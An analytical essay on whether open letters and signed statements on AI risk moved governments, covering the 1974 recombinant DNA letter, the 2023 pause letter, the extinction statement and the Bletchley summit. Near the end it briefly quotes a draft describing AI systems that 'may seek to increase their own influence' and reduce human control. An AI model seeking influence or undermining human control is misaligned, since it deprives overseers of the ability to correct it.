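# Do open letters and signed statements move governments on AI risk?

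## How a letter could move a government, and how one would know

An open letter is a published text, addressed to someone with power, that people sign to show support for it. A signed statement is a claim or principle that people put their names to, and it need not have an addressee or include a request. Since 2023, researchers, company heads, lawmakers and public figures have used both dozens of times to warn governments about advanced AI. Most of these texts concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some concern superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The requests range from support for a single bill to an outright ban. Pacing falls between the two, and means deliberately slowing or timing AI development across all leading companies, not just one.

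It is hard to establish whether a letter moved a government, because letters now appear so often that almost any government decision on AI comes after one. It helps to start with the letter's demand, which here means a requested action specific enough that one could later tell whether it happened, such as setting up an advisory committee. A request to "take the risk seriously" is too vague to count.

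### Four ways a letter might work

The simplest way a letter could move a government is by telling officials about a danger they may not know exists. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review of research on how issues reach governments, uses the term "problem brokers" for people who press officials to see something as a public problem, whether or not they have a solution to offer. A text of a few paragraphs cannot carry much technical detail, so it mostly conveys that the problem exists.

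A letter can also show that experts agree. An official who knows that some researchers are worried may not know how many there are or how respected they are, and a list of signatures shows both. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, had the stated aim of creating "common knowledge" of experts' concern. In the strict sense, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and everyone knows that everyone else does. A minister who has privately read the alarming papers can still treat the worry as a fringe view in public, but this gets harder once colleagues, opponents and journalists have all seen the same names.

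A letter can also give officials political cover. Some already want to act but fear looking foolish or losing votes. Eminent signers let them present the decision as following expert advice and share the blame if it goes wrong.

Finally, famous names draw press coverage, reporters ask ministers what they intend to do, and ministers are embarrassed if they have no answer. There is decent evidence for the early part of this chain. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of opinion pieces on AI in Swedish newspapers, cites earlier Swedish research in which the issues that got more news coverage came to seem more important to the public over time. The evidence for the later part is weaker. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, in which public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention when people were discussing the economics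 of AI, but not when they were discussing its ethics. It isn't obvious which of these a warning about extinction would count as, but if lawmakers hear it as ethics, press coverage is less likely to move them than campaigners hope.

### Agendas and the Overton window

Agenda setting is the process that determines which problems officials take up for decision. The best-known account of it comes from a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his account as three streams of activity that run in parallel, mostly independently. The first is problems competing for officials' attention. The second is policies, the ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government develop, often with no particular problem in mind. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from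 interest groups. An issue gets onto the agenda when the streams meet in a short-lived "policy window", usually with help from a "policy entrepreneur" who invests time and resources in tying a favoured solution to a current problem.

Most such windows close before anyone has used them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Attention shifts between problems too quickly for anyone to develop a new solution, so the solution may have to exist already. This is a difficulty for a letter, which mainly draws attention to a problem. It contributes a policy only if its demand is worked out, and it has little influence on elections. A letter might do nothing in the month it appears but matter a year later, when an accident sends officials looking for something to adopt. Even an accident doesn't open a window automatically, though. Signé cites work by Birkland suggesting that the result depends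 partly on whether organised groups are ready to use the moment.

Kingdon's model is more useful for describing policy change than for testing explanations of it. DeLeo and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the model, report that critics say its applications lack rigour and fail to define and measure the key concepts. One can nearly always look back at a policy that succeeded and find three streams that met.

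The Overton window, a different idea despite the similar name, is the range of policies that a politician can propose without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton developed it in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. The Center holds that politicians occasionally shift the window by endorsing something outside it, but that it usually moves as social norms slowly change. Its *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) gives the example of drunk driving in the United States. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a drunk driver killed her daughter, at a time when people were lenient about the offence. The campaign took decades, but all 50 states now have tough penalties, and a politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

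The agenda is the set of subjects that get politicians' attention, and the Overton window is the range of ideas they consider acceptable to discuss. A letter can affect either without the other. Schooling is always on the agenda, yet virtually no American politician proposes that the federal government should run every school. Similarly, a cabinet could meet about AI risk while a ban on superintelligence remained unmentionable. Politicians could also discuss a ban freely without anyone scheduling a vote on it. Some organisers openly aim to change what is acceptable. The launch post for the 2023 warning, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window. Such a shift is also the hardest effect to credit to any one letter, because it is slow and has many causes.

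### Five levels of effect

Government responses to a letter differ a great deal in what they cost the government. One can grade them on five levels:

1. *Public reply.* A minister tells reporters that the government has read the letter and shares its concern.
2. *Changed wording.* A national AI strategy that used to list bias and privacy as the dangers now adds loss of human control.
3. *Place on the agenda.* A parliamentary committee holds hearings on the problem, or a summit takes it up.
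4. *Commitment.* The government promises a particular step, such as opening an institute to test frontier models by a stated date.
5. *Binding rule.* Developers who skip the tests pay a fine, or lose a licence or public money.

A government can skip levels or slide back down. The gap between the upper levels is easy to overlook during a summit. Researchers who extended Kingdon's model distinguish the window in which an issue reaches the agenda from a later one in which officials decide. Signé reports a 2024 refinement by Øvald, in which the earlier window produces commitments rather than finished proposals, and a different set of people then bargains. The people who signed a letter usually don't take part in that bargaining.

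### Telling influence from coincidence

Researchers studying environmental diplomacy faced this problem decades ago, when they asked whether campaign groups affected treaties. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed that a group has influence when it intentionally transmits information that alters what negotiators do. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about green groups and climate policy, point out that studies often confused influence with access, activities or resources. It is easy to make the same mistake with open letters by treating thirty thousand signatures (an activity) or a meeting with the minister (access) as influence.

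Five questions bring the stricter standard to bear on a letter.

If a letter moved a government, the government must have acted after the letter appeared. That timing alone proves little, and one has to check whether the work had already begun. Officials citing the letter is better evidence, although they also cite letters to justify decisions they had already made. A distinctive phrase from the letter in an official text is strong evidence, unless both took it from another source. A match between the government's action and the letter's demand tells us more when the demand is specific, because any action would match a letter that asks only for "action".

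The last question is whether other causes, such as an AI incident or private lobbying, could explain what the government did. These rival explanations can remain even when the answers to the first four questions suggest that the letter had an effect. Lobbying is a serious candidate in AI. Signé cites research by Khanal and others that describes the largest technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", which promote some problems over others, supply the solutions, and pay for lobbying and research to support them.

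### The gene-splicing letter of 1974

A case from biology shows what a convincing answer looks like. In the early 1970s researchers learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and grow the hybrid in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how alarm spread. In 1971 a colleague telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to object to his plan to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. In the summer of 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids heard what the new methods could do and voted to write to the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy asked Berg to take charge of the question.

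The result was a one-page letter with eleven signatures. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, made four recommendations:

- Scientists everywhere should voluntarily put off two types of experiment: those that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes they did not already have, and those that linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria.
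- They should weigh carefully any plan to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA.
- The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, should immediately consider setting up a committee to assess the hazards, find ways to contain them and write guidelines.
- Scientists from all over the world should meet early the next year.

The letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. NIH set up the committee on 7 October, less than eleven weeks later. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards, with four or five voting against. Immediately afterwards the committee adopted the scientists' provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On 23 June 1976 NIH issued full guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar terms.

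The order of events and the match between the letter and the policy are therefore about as strong as such evidence gets. Officials also cited the letter. The NIH announcement of the guidelines (1976) begins their history with the scientists' call of 1974. The letter asked for procedures to "minimize the spread of such molecules within human and other populations", and the committee's official mandate contained the same phrase.

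No accident had occurred that could explain NIH's action. Berg and colleagues wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". A more serious alternative explanation is that NIH was already involved and might have acted without the Berg letter. Maxine Singer, who co-wrote the 1973 letter to the Academy, worked at NIH. By Fredrickson's account, the agency already had a biohazards committee for its own laboratories in 1972 and paid for much of the Asilomar meeting. Fredrickson was the NIH director who issued the guidelines, so he was hardly a detached witness, but documents from the time support his account. NIH would probably have written some rules for this research sooner or later, but the Berg letter best explains why it wrote them when it did and in that form.

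Two circumstances strengthen the causal case. First, the signers controlled the work. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had spliced antibiotic-resistance genes together and put them into *E. coli*, both signed, so the signers could begin to carry out the letter's main request themselves. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the halt. Second, NIH funded the vast majority of such projects and could withhold support from anyone who ignored its guidelines.

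That second circumstance also determines how to grade the outcome. The original guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) explains. Other federal agencies later agreed to require researchers they funded to follow the guidelines, which never became law. The guidelines reach the fifth level, a binding rule, because compliance was a condition of funding. Congress reached only the third level. Its members introduced at least twelve bills on the research between 1976 and 1979 and passed none, as the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff criticized the concentration of power that made the letter effective, because he thought the main funder of the research had an irreconcilable conflict of interest in regulating it.

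On the third day at Asilomar, Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent participants another open letter asking them to continue the halt until the public had a say. Accomplished molecular biologists helped write it, including Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene. The participants never formally discussed it. Expertise was evidently not enough to get the letter discussed, at least for people asking the organisers to give up control rather than exercise it. *Taking responsibility*, an essay for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, argues that Asilomar's "near-mythic" model of scientists governing themselves has bred distrust in the long run.

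AI letters start from a weaker position because most of their signers do not run the laboratories that build frontier models, and because private companies rather than a grant agency pay for most of that work.

Berg and his co-signers also gave up experiments they could have run, whereas critics of the AI letters doubt that signing one requires any sacrifice. They call this elite performativity, meaning that prominent people sign to be seen to care, giving up nothing and facing no consequence. A separate complaint, statement fatigue, is that each further letter gets less attention and response. The charge of industry hype, which concerns motive and benefit, is that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI companies' products or steer regulation in their favour.

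## The March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in the middle of March 2023. On 29 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on extreme risks from technology, released an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter asked every laboratory not to go beyond GPT-4's level for six months.

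The letter called on all AI laboratories to "pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit whether developers followed them. Other AI research and the use of existing systems could continue.

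The letter also listed longer-term tasks for policymakers and developers, including a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. None of these had a deadline, and governments were already working on some of them, so later progress on one is weak evidence that the letter had an effect. The pause and the moratorium are a better test, because either would have been easy to notice and no government seems to have been planning one anyway.

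Even this demand was vague about which AI systems it covered. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, replied in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. It did not propose a number for the threshold, which any regulator would have needed to enforce a moratorium.

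Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures at launch, including those of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. A few signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The Future of Life Institute then tightened its checks. Six months after launch, the Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) gave a total of more than 30,000. The count had reached only 31,810 by 2026, so nearly everyone who had signed by then did so in the first six months.

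### No pause and no moratorium

No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Gizmodo (2023) reported that autumn that development had sped up, with OpenAI continuing to work on newer models while Meta and Amazon invested heavily to compete. In the Institute's press release six months after the letter, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed it, complained of "lots of photo opportunities" and pointed out that no new laws had passed.

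Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the Institute's president, said in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to legitimise a worry that people kept to themselves for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He thought the letter was a great success by that standard, and credited it with leading to Senate hearings and making politicians feel comfortable asking questions.

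It is a little suspicious when an organiser replaces a checkable goal with a much softer one after the first has failed, but other signers described similarly low expectations within weeks of the launch, so Tegmark probably didn't invent this afterwards. The Senate hearings are a weaker example than he suggests, because Congress had started holding them before the letter came out. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* notes that Senator Gary Peters had led a hearing on AI's risks and opportunities earlier in March. The letter may have contributed to later hearings.

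### How officials responded

Lawmakers in Washington generally ignored the letter, and Peters had issued no statement by the end of that week. The administration responded only because a reporter asked at a 30 March briefing whether the government would regulate AI as the signers wanted (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, already addressed the challenges the letter raised. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way and that she had nothing to announce.

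The reporter then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who thought everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite halt. The transcript records laughter, some of it probably at the reporter's deadpan delivery, which Jean-Pierre remarked on. Still, the exchange gives some idea of how far the subject was from mainstream political debate that spring.

Five weeks later, on 4 May, the administration announced new steps on AI, including a plan for thousands of outside participants to evaluate models. The Institute's September release lists "emergency White House meetings" among the developments since its letter. But in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a senior official presented the steps as building on the administration's earlier work, and said the evaluators would judge the models against the Blueprint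 and an existing federal risk framework. When the letter appeared, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution had similarly told TechTarget that governments needed to upgrade the efforts they had already begun, and that the signers were wrong to assume AI needed a fundamentally new regime. The letter may have led officials to act sooner, but so may the enormous public interest in ChatGPT, and nothing in the official record distinguishes their effects.

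The European response was more substantial. On 17 April twelve members of the European Parliament published a reply, under the heading of a call to action from the European Parliament (2023). They were not a random dozen. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei were the co-rapporteurs for the AI Act, meaning the members in charge of Parliament's version of the law, and most of the others were negotiating it for their own political groups. The reply had three parts that matter here:

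- The members shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They endorsed what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention".
- They said they were determined to write rules into the AI Act specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that developers adapt to many uses. The Act had been designed around particular high-risk uses.
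- They asked the US president, Joe Biden, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a global summit on very powerful AI.

This is the best evidence that the letter affected anyone in government. The people replying cited it by name, answered within three weeks and had power over a law. Still, they attributed their rethink to the sudden arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it, which they would have been thinking about without the letter. The "core message" they accepted also differed from the letter's request. The members passed over the pause, and the letter had not asked for a summit. Tudorache called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", Fox News reported, but treated it as another sign that the subject needed political attention.

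The reply falls just short of a commitment on the five-level scale, because the twelve legislators promised only to try and could not bind the Parliament. The Institute later listed the EU's stronger draft law among the developments since the letter. That is consistent with the letter having had some influence, but the drafters were already at work, and a stronger chapter on foundation models is much weaker than a moratorium. A summit did follow in November, though Britain hosted it.

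UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had spoken up sooner, in the week the letter came out. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said it was "high time" for governments to implement the agency's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states had adopted in November 2021, Fox News reported. The Institute said UNESCO had "leveraged our letter", which seems about right. UNESCO used the sudden attention to promote an existing solution that had nothing to do with pausing, much as Kingdon's model would predict.

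### What the signers thought they were signing

Two MIT students asked early signers why they had put their names to the letter. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses, along with nearly every early signer from MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, and they spoke with 21 people in person or remotely. (They put the total number of signatures at over 50,000, but the Institute's own lower count is the safer figure.)

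Almost none of these signers signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one, and said he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signer had not read the whole text. Most also did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the concentration of power in a few companies.

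People signed the letter because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, governments or the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield was thinking of governments, and said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Joseph Kwon said he would be happy with the letter's effect on public attention even if the moratorium failed.

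The sample is small and lopsided. About three-quarters of those contacted did not take part, and the early signers were mostly people the Institute had approached personally, who may differ from the tens of thousands who signed online. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge the bias. Their findings still matter because a letter's credibility with officials comes from its early expert signers. This group agreed only that development was too fast and that the free market could not be left to manage AI alone, although a minister reading the list would naturally have inferred that hundreds of experts wanted training to stop. They disagreed about how strict regulation should be, with a few wanting controls like those on nuclear weapons and others wanting little more than scrutiny of training data.

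In a way, the twelve European legislators read the letter correctly. They set aside the pause and kept the call for attention, which was close to what many of the signers believed. A government that had adopted the pause and then turned to the signers for backing might have found less support than it expected.

### What the public thought

Americans were more favourable to a pause than the reaction in Washington might suggest. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports a poll of 2,444 US adults, conducted on 14 April for the think tank Rethink Priorities. An estimated 51% of the population supported a pause on certain kinds of AI research, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know. The poll predates the May 2023 statement on extinction, so these figures concern only the pause.

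Earlier YouGov polls had found 58–61% in support of a pause and 19–23% against. Elsey and Moss suspected that wording explained part of the difference from their own results. In one version of its question, YouGov told people that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed the letter, while Elsey and Moss said only that "some" had, and added a short opposing view from other technology leaders. Support outweighed opposition in every demographic group they examined. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and there was no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans.

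None of this shows that the letter changed anyone's mind. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a pair of polls on a different policy, a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In January 2023 a Monmouth University poll found 55% in favour and 41% against. Elsey and Moss asked a very similar question in April and found 70% in favour and 21% against. The difference is large, but the polls used different samples and methods, and GPT-4 came out between them.

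The more telling result for a politician is that most people cared little about the issue. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 4% picked AI as the likeliest cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. Elsey and Moss warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", produced on the spot by people who had never considered the question. A senator could have backed a pause without offending most voters, but few voters would have noticed if the senator had done nothing.

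Evidence from Sweden bears on Tegmark's claim that the letter made politicians comfortable with the subject. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces on AI from 2000 to 25 October 2023 and found 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in industry 15 and politicians 14. The researchers classed 11 articles as arguing about long-term risk, which included existential threats, 31 as arguing about short-term risk and 32 as not mainly arguing about risk. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

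Academics led the Swedish debate, and most of them were not warning about extinction. Articles multiplied from January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release and before the letter, and one published on 18 February accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette. The study doesn't isolate the letter's effect, and Swedish politicians may have been content to leave AI to Brussels. But if the letter had made it much easier for them to discuss losing control of AI, at least one of them would probably have written about it in the next seven months.

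### The objection from researchers the letter cited

The first work in the letter's footnotes is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticised the letter on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarking, and noted that they had proposed them first. But they thought these were "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the harms of AI are already here and result from what people and companies do with it. They want regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and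 exploitative labour practices.

The Institute answered in its FAQs that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power, and had supported rules against such harms, including the EU's AI Act. It saw no need to choose between the two sets of problems. On hype, it said that leading companies were openly trying to build human-level AI and that it knew of no natural barrier to their succeeding, though it acknowledged that it might be wrong.

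The text of the letter partly supports the Institute, since several of its policy requests would suit either camp. But the pause was in the headline, while requests such as watermarking came near the end. Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is a separate question. Prominent experts publicly disowned the letter within days, which immediately hurt its chances with governments. It gave officials who wanted to wait a reason to do so, and made the long list of signatures much less convincing as a sign of expert agreement.

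### What a rejected demand can do

The demand for a pause did give people something specific to react to. Pollsters could ask the public about it, which would have been difficult with a general plea for caution. Struckman and Kupiec praised the letter for making a concrete proposal, which they thought had brought very different people together. The demand may also have helped the European legislators, who could promise new rules for foundation models and still look moderate compared with a proposal to halt development. This last effect is a guess, because none of the legislators said so.

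The White House responded by pointing to its existing Blueprint, UNESCO to its Recommendation and the legislators to the Act they were already drafting. No such text existed for a moratorium. The letter mentioned one in a single sentence, which named no law under which a government could order it and no agency to enforce it. The Institute published a policy paper on 12 April, two weeks after the letter and after the first wave of attention.

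The letter's FAQs cite the Asilomar conference as proof that scientists have paused before, but Berg's co-signers were halting their own experiments. The Institute said that in 2023 only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything beyond GPT-4. It believed that these companies would like a pause but feared that pausing would lose them ground to competitors. Only an agreement among all the companies or a government order could remove that fear, and the signers could not provide either.

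The six-month deadline also made the failure easy to see. When it passed in September, the Institute asked for registration of large computing resources, audits and licences for powerful systems, all of which a legislature could enact without immediately stopping anyone's work. Albergotti asked Tegmark whether the world needed another letter soon, and Tegmark said the ideas were already there and politicians now had to act. By then the Center for AI Safety had tried a very different text, a single sentence about extinction with no demand.

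## The 2023 extinction statement and what governments did next

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement with more than 350 signatures. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was addressed to no one and contained no demand, so governments could not turn it down as they could the pause letter two months earlier, and no one could later check whether they had complied.

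HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. A professor who wanted strict licensing and a chief executive who feared it could both sign. At 22 words, the statement was also less likely to be signed unread, as the longer pause letter had been by at least one signer.

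The other aim was to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. The Center for AI Safety wrote in a short preamble that people found it difficult to voice concerns about them, and that it hoped to "open up discussion". Some industry leaders who signed had until then expressed their concerns only in private. This approach left the statement vague. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the sentence left out what the dangers were, how to reduce them and who should do it. Hendrycks came closer to a request when he called for guardrails and new institutions in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but the statement people had signed did not include those proposals.

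The signers fell into four broad groups:

- *AI scientists.* Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, headed the list. The authors of the standard textbook on AI signed too, as did professors at Chinese universities.
- *Company leaders.* Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, along with executives from Microsoft and Google.
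- *Specialists in other dangers.* These included professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.
- *Politicians and public figures.* Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, signed, and so did the singer Grimes.

Meta's leaders were missing, as was its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which spared it the fakes that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter. For officials, the new element was the heads of the three leading laboratories, none of whom had signed that letter. (Critics think their presence makes the warning less trustworthy.)

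### From a tweet to a summit

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter that week and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports that he told broadcasters he wanted people to be reassured. He cited a meeting he had already held with the heads of AI companies as evidence that the government was handling the matter.

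In Washington, John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, responded at a 31 May briefing that was mostly about Ukraine and China, after a reporter asked whether the Council took the warning seriously. Kirby said the administration had taken both the promise and the challenges of AI seriously since coming into office, mentioned its recent meeting with company heads, and concluded that "we're taking this extremely seriously", according to the White House transcript.

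In March, the press secretary and others had laughed at a reporter's question, as Asher described in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023). Nobody laughed this time. The March reporter had quoted only one researcher, so the comparison is imperfect, but this is roughly how a statement meant to open up discussion should work, because a reporter who can cite Hinton and the head of OpenAI is harder to laugh at. Still, both governments had only replied publicly, the lowest of the five levels, and both had pointed to things they were already doing.

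On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers to the statement, without naming it, as a warning the previous week from "dozens of leading experts" that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons. It also quotes Hassabis and Amodei, who had both signed the statement, welcoming the summit.

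Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual State of the Union address on 13 September. ANSA (2023) reported that she attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. Proposing an institution went further than a public reply, although she could not create a global panel alone.

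Sunak went further on 26 October, six days before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), which also quoted the sentence in full. He told listeners not to lose sleep over the risk and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never materialise. But he argued that political leaders had a duty to take it seriously and act, because many of the companies building the technology were giving the warning themselves. This is an unusually clear explanation from a politician of why it matters who signs a statement, and the signatories he had in mind were the companies.

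Sunak then announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new types of AI, and proposed an international expert panel to report on the science. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate", he said, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Because the extinction statement did not demand licences or a moratorium, he could quote its grave warning and reject new laws soon afterwards without contradicting anything the signers had agreed on.

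### What Bletchley kept

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to a joint text, which appears in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Set beside the extinction statement, it looks like this:

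| | Extinction statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | "extinction" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Comparable dangers | pandemics and nuclear war | none |
| How it might happen | not specified | intentional misuse, or "unintended issues of control" |
| Importance | "a global priority" | understanding and addressing the risks is "especially urgent" |
| What to do | not specified | shared research, safety testing, national policies, more summits |

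The declaration kept the statement's general idea that AI might do enormous damage and that countries should deal with this together, but none of its distinctive wording. It mentions biotechnology as a field in which AI could cause harm, but does not rank AI with pandemics as the statement did. The passage on catastrophe comes in the fourth paragraph, after human rights, fairness, bias and privacy.

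The declaration's signers also worried about losing control of AI systems. The 22-word statement does not mention this, so officials must have taken the concern from somewhere else. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quotes a blunter draft, dated 16 October, which described AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence" and reduce human control. Negotiators evidently softened this language. The final text refers instead to "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and in several places it replaces "dangerous" with "significant" or "harmful". None of the passages quoted in the article mentions extinction, so Britain had probably left it out before negotiations began.

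A phrase shared with the extinction statement would have been strong evidence of influence, but the Bletchley Declaration contains none. Sunak and von der Leyen, however, both quoted the statement word for word in speeches. In Overton's terms, by November a European leader could mention extinction in a formal speech without ridicule, but 28 governments writing together would not go beyond "catastrophic".

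### What was already under way

The order of events is weaker evidence of the statement's influence than it looks, because the British government was already discussing existential threats from AI with company heads. On 24 May, six days before the statement came out, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published the same day. Sunak told them that work on AI safety would increasingly be international and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. The company heads agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which already had £100 million.

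That record already shows much of the later British response. In October, Sunak presented the AI Safety Institute as a further step made possible by the taskforce, which had been funded before the statement. He had also been willing to talk about existential danger before the statement, at least in an official summary. All three of his visitors signed the statement, and they had quite possibly agreed to do so before they met him. If so, the meeting and the statement both resulted from the companies' earlier decision to talk openly about extinction.

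It is harder to tell when the British government decided to hold the summit. The announcement came only eight days after the statement, which seems a short time to conceive an international summit and get it ready to announce. The occasion for the announcement was Sunak's trip to Washington, which the White House had publicised on the morning the statement appeared (Rev, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and Director Shalanda Young*, 2023). Members of the European Parliament had asked for a summit in April, and in its announcement the British government also credited discussions in May at Hiroshima among the G7, the group of large advanced economies. The government may still have decided late, and the statement may have helped to settle the decision or made "safety" the obvious theme, but Sunak had other reasons for holding a summit.

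Cheddar's *Artificial Intelligence Raises Risk of Extinction, Experts Warn* links governments' scramble for regulation to a broader cause, the new generation of chatbots, above all ChatGPT. According to the White House, a senior American official was already telling reporters on 4 May that reducing AI's present harms would provide the basis for responding to much more powerful technologies later. Chatbots explain why governments were suddenly interested in AI but not, by themselves, why anyone talked about extinction, because most of the trouble people had with chatbots that spring involved false information and cheating in schools.

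Hinton is a better candidate for that. He had recently left Google to speak more freely, and he told a conference at MIT that AI might "keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running". A scientist of his standing would have reached ministers with or without a petition. His influence is hard to separate from the statement's, since his name came first on it and much of its authority came from him.

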